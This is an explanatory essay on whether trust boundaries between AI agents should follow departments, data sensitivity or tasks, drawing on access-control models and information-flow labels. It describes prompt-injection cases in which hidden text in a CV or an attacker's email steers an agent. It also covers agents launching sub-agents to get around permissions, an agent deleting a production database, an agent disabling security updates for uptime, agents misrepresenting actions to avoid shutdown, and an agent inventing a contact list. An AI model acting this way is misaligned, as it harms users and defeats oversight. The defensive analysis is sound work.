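# Should trust boundaries between AI agents follow the organization, the data or the task?

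## AI agents, their permissions and how their failures spread

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts through software tools in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning a step, acting through the available tools and observing the outcome. In an example from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent searches the mailbox, opens messages and writes to the disk. Nobody specified these steps beforehand; the agent chooses each action based on the result of the last one, and its actions change things outside the conversation.

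A company that runs many agents has to decide which agents share permissions, memory and messages, and which it keeps apart. These boundaries could follow the company's departments, the sensitivity of its data or the needs of each task. The choice matters because a failing agent can harm only what it can reach, directly or through other agents.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. To open a mailbox or query a database for its principal, the agent needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves who is asking or what they may do. The agent can use a user's credential or one issued to its own identity.

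Borrowing is easy to set up because the agent uses the access its user already has, but it can expose data when somebody else uses the agent. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which reports practitioners' worries about managing agents, a governance professional in healthcare describes an employee with access to patient records who builds an agent and lets a colleague use it. The colleague has no access to the records but can now get them by asking the agent. Delegation is a more controlled form of borrowing. Under OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, a service issues a token that lets software act for a user within set limits, without needing the user's password.

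The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, advises giving each agent unique keys or certificates and blocking any agent not listed in a registry. Separate identities let a company trace an action to one agent and revoke that agent's access without affecting the others.

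An agent with its own identity can still have far too much access. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an assistant for software developers that runs on company-wide credentials. A developer who cannot open a certain code repository asks the assistant to fetch the code, and it does, without anyone exploiting a software flaw. As in the healthcare case, the request is fulfilled under authority that is not the requester's own.

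### What an agent can reach

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format in which a server offers tools and data to a model. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that the protocol relies mainly on OAuth to authorize agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), however, an agent that has authenticated to such a server implicitly gains access to every tool on it, without a separate check for each. If a server offers one tool for reading invoices and another for paying them, an agent that connected to read invoices can also pay them.

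Agents also interact by sending messages, delegating tasks, starting sub-agents, and reading and writing the same files or stored memory. Reid and colleagues count any such channel as a link, so two agents that never exchange a message may still affect each other through a shared document. Few of the companies they consulted in mid-2026 had built systems of deliberately connected agents, apart from coding tools that assign work to several agents at once. They had not yet seen a company intentionally connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. But agents serving different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, so a company may have links between agents that nobody designed.

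A trust boundary is a line where software or a person checks requests, data or messages before anyone relies on them. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify five places for such lines: between user and agent, agent and tool, decision and execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment. A company may enforce a permission boundary, an isolation boundary or both at these places.

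A permission boundary limits what an agent may read, change or call. A database enforces one when it refuses an agent's request to delete a table. An isolation boundary separates memory, files, network or messages so that one agent cannot see or affect another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that read-only access limits changes but not disclosure, because anything the agent can read may leave through its output. Without isolation, an agent that can read customer records but not alter them could post them to a shared folder, where agents that have no permission to query the database can see them.

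Isolation between agents is often partial, though, closing some channels between them and leaving others open. Programmers commonly give each coding agent its own worktree, a separate working copy of a codebase in the version-control system Git. The agents then edit separate files, but they still share the repository's metadata and branch references, which any of them may be able to change.

### Blast radius and the confused deputy

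The blast radius of a failing agent is everything it can reach before it needs a new authorization decision. Jarmak recounts a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The company could not recover its backups, because the same credential gave access to both the live database and the backup store. This is one person's account, and it does not make clear why the agent deleted anything. But the permissions were clearly flawed, because an identity with access to the main system could also reach the backups the operator was relying on if that system failed.

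A list of an agent's tools is not enough to work out its blast radius. An agent with no permission to delete a backup might still be able to take on an administrator's role, edit the access policy, or have an unrestricted helper service delete it. Network routes and mounted files count too. A warning in the agent's prompt may make a bad action less likely, but it does not reduce the blast radius because the agent can still take that action.

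The definition depends heavily on the phrase "new authorization decision". In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer-support agent relies on approvals cached at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component in its workflow, and the agent keeps using those approvals for sensitive account functions that should require a check each time. Poor separation then lets the attacker move on to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. Fresh checks would have kept the account functions outside the radius, and isolating the agents would have kept billing outside it.

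Some of the widest blast radii arise when one party uses another's authority. A confused deputy is an actor who has authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. According to the essay, the company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

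Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler's position as a program that "serves two masters". It used the user's authority to write the debugging file and the company's authority to write the statistics, and it could not indicate which it was using. Hardy favored using capabilities instead. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. To send output to the billing file, a user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

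Agents are easier to confuse than the compiler, which at least received a file name as a file name. A language model receives its principal's request, the documents it opens, the descriptions of its tools and other agents' messages all as text, and text from any of them can steer it. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing hostile instructions in content that the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Another agent can also take the attacker's role. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks permission for an action and asks a permitted agent to carry it out, and the second agent treats the request as sanctioned.

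### Four kinds of failure

An agent misled by prompt injection acts on an outsider's wishes. In an example from The Record, a cybersecurity news site, a job applicant hides text in a CV instructing the screening system to approve the candidate, and the system may treat it as a command. Forbidding agents to follow anything they read would not solve the problem. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent can't learn a tool unless the tool's documentation changes its behavior. Likewise, an agent asked to summarize one issue in a project tracker may find that it depends on a second issue and sensibly summarize both. An attack differs from this in where the new instruction came from and how far it moves the task, and current agents have poor means of establishing the source.

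An AI agent can make a mistake without being attacked. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent receives a travel request with no departure airport, assumes that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. The agent has every permission it needs to make this purchase. A permission boundary could limit how much it spends, but could not correct a wrong assumption about where the traveler lives.

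An agent may also break its rules unprompted while pursuing a goal that its principal set. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime that disables security updates because they force reboots. If it is refused a permission, such an agent may try another route to the same end, so a trust boundary's indirect paths to a permission matter as much as the direct one. The Directorate also warns that agents can misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown or constraint, so an agent's own account of what it did may be unreliable.

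A failure can also spread from one agent to others. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work side by side, spent four days looking for a contact list that one agent had invented. Each agent in the experiment has its own computer, email account and memory, but they share a group chat and a file system. While the agents were organizing an event, OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Reid and colleagues report that every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, even though people repeatedly told them it was not. A person ended the search after it had taken more than eight hours of each agent's time.

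These were 2025 models, and a single episode is not enough to estimate how often such things happen. But permission boundaries would have still let the belief spread through a shared folder, because the agents were allowed to create files there. Separate computers did not help either, because the belief spread through the chat and the files. Hostile instructions can spread the same way. Jing and colleagues describe research in which one compromised agent passes malicious instructions to others in its ordinary messages. They add that shared memory makes the damage harder to undo, because poisoned entries can remain after the original exchange ends.

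Several agents can also fail together without one causing another to fail. Companies often run many copies of one agent, and a flaw in its design is present in every copy. Agents that get their instructions from the same source can also share an error. In a system that Jarmak built, a controller once gave several agents in separate worktrees the wrong starting version of the code. Isolating agents from one another doesn't stop such an error from reaching them, although it may limit what each agent does with it.

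### Three ways to draw the lines

Organizational boundaries follow departments, reporting lines or legal entities, so finance agents share information with one another but not with sales agents. Data boundaries follow the sensitivity or trustworthiness of information, usually through labels, so an agent that has read confidential or suspect material is limited in where it can send anything. Task boundaries follow what one piece of work needs and last only as long as that work. They apply least privilege, the rule that an actor holds only the permissions its job requires.

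There is no settled practice on whether trust boundaries between AI agents should follow the organization, the data or the task. In a February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public whether agent identities should be tied to organizational boundaries and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. They also asked whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task.

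A company can combine the three kinds of boundary. A payroll agent might belong to the finance department, read salary data but no medical records, and lose its access when the monthly run ends. But the boundaries will not always coincide. To settle one disputed refund, agents from the support, billing and legal departments may need the same customer file for an afternoon. A company that has separated its agents by department must then either allow access across departments or have people transfer the file.

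## The case for boundaries that follow the organization

Companies already divide people, data and responsibility among departments, and many use software that grants access according to a person's job. Supporters of organizational boundaries would put agents into this structure instead of building a second one. A finance agent would get its access from the finance department, and someone in that department would be responsible for it. Conway's law says that organizations build systems that resemble their own communication structures. If that is true, the company's software may already be divided in the same way.

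### Someone to answer for each agent

Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not deter agents, so they recommend linking each agent to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behavior. Departments are a natural place to find these owners. The head of accounts payable, for example, already answers for mistaken payments and knows the work well enough to notice when an agent starts making strange payments.

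Microsoft has built a version of this into Entra Agent ID, its system for managing agents' identities. Every agent identity must have a sponsor, a person or group that is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Sponsors typically come from the team that uses the agent, and they can switch it off but cannot change how it authenticates. The agent may also have an owner, who maintains its settings and credentials, and a manager, who is above it in the company's hierarchy and can request access for it.

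Sponsors also help with security incidents. A security team that sees an agent download thousands of invoices may not know whether this is theft or the annual audit, but someone in finance will. The sponsor can judge whether the behavior is expected and authorize the team to suspend the agent or change its permissions. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) restricts which groups can be sponsors, so that administrators can quickly and reliably find out who is responsible for an agent.

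Requiring a sponsor does not guarantee that anyone monitors the agent. One agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, and if a user creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, the system may appoint that user. Microsoft's documentation describes what a company can record with the product but doesn't show how well companies use it.

*Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) pointed out that many organizations own the information their employees work with, so employees should not decide for themselves who else gets access. For example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but may not pass that authority to a nurse. By this standard, the healthcare employee who let a colleague reach patient records through an agent gave away access that belonged to the employer.

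Drawing on experience with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026) argues that ownership may be patchy in practice. Someone who checks an agent's answer against the document it cites may still not know whether anybody keeps that document accurate.

The law can also give a company reasons to name an owner for each agent. *Control 2.26*, an unofficial guide to Entra Agent ID, cites section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. Under the guide's interpretation, which is not a regulator's ruling, a company must document who has access to its financial reporting systems, attribute that access to someone and review it, so an agent without an accountable owner leaves a gap. This argument supports naming owners more than separating agents, since a company could name an owner for every agent and still let all the agents share their data.

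### Role-based access control

An organization chart shows who reports to whom, but usually not what each person may access or spend. Stoller (2026), in *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like*, suggests that future charts could track system access, spending authority and where agents fit. Companies commonly use role-based access control, in which they assign permissions to job roles and whoever holds a role gets its permissions.

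Ferraiolo and Kuhn gave the idea an early formal definition. The main US security standard at the time covered two kinds of access control. One let users share files they controlled as they chose, and the other compared a label on the information with the reader's clearance, as the military does. Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that many businesses and civilian agencies needed something else, because their main concern was who could perform which actions on which information.

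An administrator first defines a role, such as bank teller, and lists the transactions it allows. A transaction is a procedure together with the data it uses, for instance recording a deposit in the savings file. The administrator then assigns users to the role. When a user tries to carry out a transaction, the system applies three rules:

1. The user must have an active role.
2. The active role must be one that the administrator has authorized for that user.
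3. The transaction must be one that the active role allows.

In the paper's notation, the third rule is exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s)), where AR(s) is the active role of a subject s and TA gives the transactions authorized for a role. This means s can execute transaction t only if t is authorized for that role. The rule doesn't require that s be able to execute every authorized transaction, so a company can add further restrictions. A trainee could hold the supervisor role but be able to execute only some of its transactions.

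Permission to run specific transactions allows finer distinctions than permission to read and write files. A teller recording a deposit and an accounting supervisor correcting one need to read and write the same files, but they run different transactions. An agent's tools can work in the same way. A tool that only records deposits is safer to give an agent than general permission to write to the savings file.

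*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) sets out the model in more detail. A user can hold several roles, and a role can have many users. During a session a user can activate only the roles that the work requires, which limits the damage from a mistake. Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's hospital example, a doctor can carry out every transaction open to an intern, plus some that an intern cannot.

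A company can apply this to an agent by registering it as a user and assigning it a role. An invoice agent's role might let it read invoices and draft payments but not change a supplier's bank details. The company could also cap the permissions available to any agent in the finance department. Reid and colleagues recommend managing agents within the company's existing access system rather than letting them share accounts or borrow employees' credentials.

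In a role hierarchy, a finance director's agent that took on the director's role would acquire the permissions of every role beneath it, even if its job was to format a report. Activating a junior role for that session would avoid this.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn considered roles the only logical choice for organizations with high staff turnover. When someone joins or leaves, an administrator can change their role memberships without reconsidering each permission. Agents turn over faster than most workforces, since a company may start and stop them many times a day. Roles save this work only if someone keeps the roles themselves up to date.

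Software outside the model has to enforce the roles. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to do it themselves, using two invented companies with 20 roles each. In tests on instructions adapted from an existing dataset, even the best model granted about 18% of the requests it should have refused. These were small models, and current ones would probably do better. But a database that checks the agent's role will refuse a forbidden request however persuasively it is worded.

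### Separating duties

Separation of duties prevents one person from completing a sensitive process alone. In the usual example, the person who initiates a payment is not allowed to authorize it, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice.

Suppose an agent in a purchasing role drafts a payment to a supplier. The payment system records the agent's identity, holds the money, and blocks the agent from approving the payment because its role does not include approvals. A person or agent in a treasury role then compares the draft with the order and the delivery record, and approves or rejects it. Hostile instructions hidden in the supplier's invoice might lead the purchasing agent to draft a fraudulent payment, but that agent could not release the money. The same instructions may also mislead an approving agent if it reads the invoice.

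Companies can separate duties statically or dynamically. Static separation forbids anyone from holding conflicting roles. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues define it by a set of roles and a number *n*, where no user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. For the payment, the set contains the requesting and approving roles, and *n* is 2. Dynamic separation lets a user hold both roles but not approve a payment they initiated, so the system must check the user's identity as well as the role.

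If agents share an account, dynamic separation fails because the system cannot tell them apart. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a distinct identifier for each running copy of an agent. Even this may not be enough when agents can start other agents. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks permission for an action and launches a second agent to carry it out. A purchasing agent might create its own approver this way. A new agent should get no more authority than the one that started it. Where agents may hold both the purchasing and approving roles, the payment system should also treat the new agent and the one that started it as a single user.

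Separation of duties also assumes that the second party judges independently. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Separate roles do not remove such shared errors, and they do not help if the approver relies on false information from the other side. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, part of a financial-industry framework for AI risks, describes a compromised fraud-detection agent that gives payment agents false clearances, so they let fraudulent transactions through. An approver needs its own evidence, and for large payments it should probably be a person.

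### Treating agents as insiders

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat AI models as insider risks. Nadella (2026) wrote in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that engineers can trace the behavior of traditional software to particular code but cannot trace a model's output to particular training data or settings. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions.

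Nadella compares models to insiders because any capable actor with access to important systems may make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. Companies have long managed this risk among employees by establishing who each person is, limiting their privileges and logging what they do. Nadella wants the controls on a model to sit outside it, where it cannot tamper with them. He also wants companies to assume from the start that the model is compromised, and to ensure that an authorized person can always stop it in the middle of a task. Using other models as monitors can help, but Nadella warns that this may leave a company with "nested black boxes".

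Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November. Neely adds that a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights on the treasury account, because being able to do something is different from having the authority to do it.

Nadella argues for limits on each model, but his argument does not require those limits to follow departments. But companies often set employees' access by job, so a company that treats an agent like an employee is likely to start by basing the agent's access on a job role. Microsoft sells software for managing agents' identities, so Nadella has a commercial interest in his conclusion.

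Some vendors already sell agents by job. *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles* (Mitchell, 2026) describes agents that the Boston company CollectivIQ offers for roles such as recruitment, project management and software engineering. Each has a specific function but can operate across the business software that employees already use. An agent's job title alone therefore does not determine what it can reach. If a recruitment agent can search the whole company's email, a mistake or compromise could do much more damage than its title suggests.

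The comparison with employees is weaker on speed. Reid and colleagues note that a failure can pass through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene. A manager who reviews an employee's work every Friday may catch a problem in time, but an agent could have repeated the same error thousands of times by then. The department's manager should decide its limits, but those limits have to work automatically.

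### The edge of the company

The boundary around a whole organization has a stronger basis than the boundaries between its departments. A framework that Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026 helps explain why. It sorts systems into three tiers by the weakest governance shared by any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent and can set their permissions, inspect their records and shut them down. Under federated governance, several organizations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. Each organization controls its own agents and depends on the agreement and shared infrastructure for the rest. In open environments, no central authority governs the agents, so an organization should distrust unknown agents by default and verify every interaction.

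The least governed connection determines a system's tier, so one outside agent can change the tier. A company may govern every agent in its customer-service system until a customer contacts the system through an AI browser. If the customer has logged in and will reliably follow the terms of use, the system falls under federated governance. An unknown customer's agent would make the system an open environment.

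Interactions with agents outside the company are harder to see and undo. A company cannot inspect the design or current state of another company's agent, and each side keeps its own logs. If its own agent sends data out or makes a binding commitment, the company needs the other party's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or the law to reverse this, and all of these are much slower than the agents.

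The company usually has more options when data passes between its own departments. If a sales agent wrongly receives a salary file from finance, the company can suspend the agent, read the logs on both sides and delete the copies it finds. It can also change the boundary between the departments, since it set that boundary itself. Departmental boundaries may still prevent such mistakes, but the main reason to use them is the convenience of existing ownership and access systems, whereas the outer boundary is where the company's authority ends.

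Some boundaries inside a company are more like its outer boundary. Reid and colleagues allow "organization" to mean a division or even a team, if it is a unit of governing authority, and their examples of federated governance include agents that cross between business units. If a banking group has a foreign subsidiary whose customer records head office may not lawfully see, agents in the two parts are more like agents in separate companies. When nobody has the authority to inspect, stop and reverse what happens on both sides of an internal boundary, it should have the same checks as the company's outer boundary.

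### When work crosses departments

The main objection to departmental boundaries is that a lot of work crosses them. FINOS notes that agents for customer service, risk assessment, compliance, trading and fraud detection may have to share information or hand tasks to one another. One team may be able to deal with a failure that stays within its function, but if the failure spreads, the company has to coordinate its response across several systems and may be accountable under several sets of regulations.

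Departments may also be a poor way to divide the agents' work. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) think that designers of agent systems should learn from human organizations, where structure controls people by allocating tasks and dividing resources. But they don't recommend copying the organization chart. In one kind of medical system they discuss, each agent has a specialty, much like a hospital department, which helps the system select the right experts. In another, each agent handles a few tasks in a standard workflow, and the predictable path makes it easier to find errors and enforce rules. Some more elaborate systems combine the two.

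Supporters of organizational boundaries can respond by allowing exceptions and supervised handoffs. In Microsoft's system, an agent starts with limited permissions. The agent, its owner or its sponsor can then request an access package, which is a bundle of further permissions. The sponsor gives a business reason for the request. To settle the disputed refund, a support agent could get temporary access to the billing record without joining the billing department.

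With a supervised handoff, the support agent would not need that access. It would send the billing agent a form with only the necessary details. Reid and colleagues give the example of an insurance agent that passes on a claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents in fixed fields. Software can check that the form is complete, and a person can review unusual cases. The receiving agent must still check that its principal has authorized each privileged action, to avoid becoming a confused deputy.

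These arrangements take people's time. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests can tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. They suggest using automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and reserving human review for those with serious or permanent effects.

A company that makes only a few exceptions to its departmental boundaries each week can examine each one. If most of its work crosses departments, the exceptions, rather than the boundaries, determine what its agents can reach. For each exception, the company also has to decide which records the agent may see and for how long, and it can't determine either from the organization chart.

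## The case for boundaries that follow data sensitivity

In the disputed refund case, supporters of data boundaries would attach the rule to the customer file instead of to the three departments that need it. A label on the file would list who may receive its contents, no matter which agent had read them.

This approach gives priority to keeping private information from people who should not have it and preventing untrusted text from steering what an agent does. Suppose a recruitment agent can read salary records and send email, as its job requires. It opens a CV that contains hidden instructions, follows them, and emails the salaries to the applicant. A boundary around the human resources department would not prevent either harm, because the salaries, the CV and the email tool are all inside it.

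Researchers working for the US Air Force wrote formal rules against both harms in the 1970s, and the systems that now apply labels to agents build on those rules.

### Keeping secrets in

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modelled a computer whose users had different clearances. Each program acting for a user (a "subject") and each file (an "object") has a classification, such as confidential or secret, and a set of need-to-know categories, such as project names. A program can read a file only if the program's classification is at least as high as the file's and its categories include all of the file's. Someone with secret clearance for one project therefore cannot read even a confidential file about another.

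A rule about reading is not enough, because a program that may read a secret file could copy it into a public one. Later volumes of the work added a rule about writing, known as the star property. If L(s) is the level of a subject and L(o) the level of an object, the two rules are:

- *s* may read *o* only if L(o) ≤ L(s).
- *s* may write to *o* only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

If a company has public, internal and confidential files, an agent working at the internal level can read the website and the staff handbook but not the merger plans. It can add a note to the merger file, since this reveals nothing to people at lower levels, but it cannot publish on the website.

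Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, explained the second rule. A program that can read a high-level file while writing to a low-level one might copy information down. The low-level file's label would then be wrong, and the system could no longer rely on labels to locate its secrets. The system should therefore refuse that combination of accesses without waiting to see what the program does. This rule suits language models because it is hard to tell whether a sentence in a model's output draws on something confidential that the model read earlier.

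Bell made two allowances that are riskier with agents. One lets a subject work below its full clearance, so that it can write to less sensitive files, provided it has no files open that are more sensitive than those. An agent's context, the text that the model receives at each step, may still include the contents of a closed file, so the agent would need a fresh context before working at a lower level. The other allowance exempts subjects from the writing rule if somebody has demonstrated that they would never mix information from different levels. Nobody can demonstrate this for a model that follows instructions in the documents it reads.

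### Keeping untrusted text out

Kenneth Biba turned the rules round in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). One of the report's examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so very few should be able to change it. A secrecy level cannot express this. Biba added a separate integrity level, I, based on the damage that improper changes could do. The strict version of the policy has three rules:

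- *s* may read *o* only if I(s) ≤ I(o).
- *s* may write to *o* only if I(o) ≤ I(s).
- *s₁* may call on *s₂* to act only if I(s₂) ≤ I(s₁).

Suppose a company gives its suppliers' bank details a high integrity level and emails from strangers a low one. An agent that updates the bank details must work at the high level, so it may not read those emails. A second agent may read them, but it works at the low level and may not change the bank details. The third rule also forbids the second agent from asking the first to change them, which prevents a confused deputy attack, where a less privileged agent gets a more privileged one to misuse its access.

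A company needs to label data for both secrecy and trustworthiness because they are different properties. A stranger's email may contain no secrets and still be untrustworthy, while the payroll is both secret and trusted.

Biba's report also describes a looser "ring" policy. It keeps the limits on writing and calling but lets a program read anything, so the program itself must check what it reads. An agent with carefully chosen permissions and no record of what it has read works under roughly this policy. Its safety then depends on the model distinguishing data from instructions, and the NCSC warns that models do not inherently do this.

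### Rules that depend on what someone has already seen

Sensitive data can't always be ranked by secrecy. A bank's file on one oil company is no more secret than its file on a competitor, but the same analyst should not see both. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized the barriers that British financial firms used to prevent this. The model puts all the files about one client into a dataset and groups the datasets of competing clients into a conflict-of-interest class. A person may open a file if it is in a dataset they have already used, or in a class from which they have opened nothing.

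In Brewer and Nash's example, a firm holds data on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst can open any of the three first. After opening one oil company's data, the analyst can still open Bank A's, but the system refuses access to the other oil company's. Brewer and Nash argued that the Bell-LaPadula model could not represent this properly. If a colleague falls ill and a manager wants the analyst to take over a client, the system needs a record of which clients' data the analyst has already opened, and a clearance does not provide one.

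They also had to restrict writing. Suppose one analyst can read the data of Oil Company A and Bank A, and another can read the data of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's data into Bank A's file, the second can learn both oil companies' secrets without opening a forbidden file. Nobody may therefore write to one client's dataset while able to read another client's data, unless that data is sanitized (disguised so that readers cannot identify the company). An analyst who has read two clients' unsanitized data can write to neither dataset.

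The policy requires at least as many analysts as there are clients in the largest conflict class. Meeting this requirement costs less with agents than with people, because a company can start a new agent for each client. But Brewer and Nash insisted on tracking the person rather than each program, because otherwise anyone could use two programs to see both oil companies' data. An employee could do the same with two agents, so a company has to keep one access history for all the agents that report to the same person.

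### How labels follow an agent's work

Everything an agent reads goes into the same context, so labeling each document is not enough. Information-flow control also labels the context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for agents that call tools. The context takes the combined label of all its inputs, and before each tool call, software outside the model checks that label against the company's policy for that tool.

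*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) represents a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is how much the company trusts it. Combining data labeled (R, t) with data labeled (R′, t′) gives the label (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)). Only people who may read both inputs may read the result, which is only as trusted as the less trusted input.

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One email comes from an attacker and tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Call the user Ana, the manager Ben and a colleague Chloe, and suppose the company trusts text only from its own staff. The label on the agent's context changes as follows:

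| What enters the context | Who may read the context now | Is the context trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Chloe's email about the project | Ana, Ben and Chloe | Yes |
| The attacker's email | Ana, Ben and Chloe | No |

If the model now tries to forward a message to the attacker, the call fails two checks. The attacker is not among the permitted readers, and the policy forbids sending anything outside the company from an untrusted context. The software refuses the call regardless of how the email affected the model. The reader check would also stop the agent from accidentally sending the summary to a wrong address.

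Sending the summary to Ben passes the check on readers, but the company's policy determines whether it passes the check on trust. The company might let untrusted text reach an employee, who can judge it, or it might require Ana to confirm first. If the company forbids all email from an untrusted context, the agent cannot do what Ana asked.

The timing of the check also matters. One tool in Kravchenko and colleagues' tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. Software that checked only the context before the call would find nothing confidential, and would detect the ledger only after the email had been sent. Their system, APPA, instead works out what the label would be after the call and checks that. APPA also checks the tool's result before the result reaches the model.

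Tools that seem only to read can also disclose information. Costa and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to observe the effects of a web search, for instance in a website's visitor statistics. If an agent has read the merger plans and searches for the target company's name, the query may reveal the plan, so the policy has to treat the search engine as a recipient. Some leaks are beyond any such policy. Sandhu notes in a tutorial on these models that they do not cover covert channels, through which a program signals indirectly, for instance through the timing of its actions.

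### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Companies can apply a simpler version of the same idea without labelling any data. In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The recruitment agent has all three abilities. An attacker can put instructions in the content such an agent reads, telling it to find the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents that theft.

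Meta turned this into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If the work needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. A company can check this from a list of the agent's tools and data sources before starting the agent.

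The rule is coarser than labels, so it can be too strict or too lenient. It would require supervision for an agent that has all three properties even if the agent has read only trusted files so far, whereas a label changes only when the agent reads something untrusted. It would also allow an agent to read strangers' messages and post from the company's public account without supervision, although the agent could embarrass the company without access to private data.

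Dividing the three abilities among several agents may not help either. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a known attack on Android phones, in which an app with access to email credentials passes them to an app with access to the internet. Neither app could steal the credentials alone. An agent with private data could likewise pass it to an agent that can send email, so a label has to stay with the information when it moves between agents.

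Ji and colleagues built a system called SEAgent that gives security attributes to each agent, tool and document database, and records the path that information takes through them. A company's policies then determine which paths to allow, block or refer to the user. In their smart-home test case, guests can leave messages but only the owner should be able to open the front door. If a guest hides an instruction to open the door in a message that the owner's agent reads, SEAgent records the path from the message to the lock, so a policy can block it.

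SEAgent stopped every attack in the benchmarks that Ji and colleagues used, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. With IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates each tool behind its own model, task success fell by up to 34%. Tracking information may therefore reduce task success less than isolating every tool. But Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to, so their results are weak evidence of how well SEAgent would restrain an agent that looks for ways around its own restrictions.

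### The problem of accumulating labels

The main objection to data boundaries is that a combined label can only become more restrictive. Once Ana's agent has read the attacker's email, its context remains untrusted for the rest of the session, even if the remaining work is unrelated to that email. An agent that answers customers' messages would have an untrusted context from the first message onward.

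Biba had already seen this problem in the report's "low-water mark" policy, which lowers a program's integrity level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. A program could therefore lose write access to files it needed to change, with "no recovery short of reinitializing the subject".

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the label can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times, where |U| is the number of possible readers and |T| the number of trust levels. With three readers and two trust levels, it takes at most four steps to reach an untrusted context that nobody may receive. They also prove that an agent blocked for lack of trust, or because a recipient is not allowed, cannot clear the block by reading more, so the company has to provide another way to proceed.

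#### Hiding data from the model

An agent can sometimes avoid reading the restrictive data. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that stores such data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then forward an email to Ben without seeing its text.

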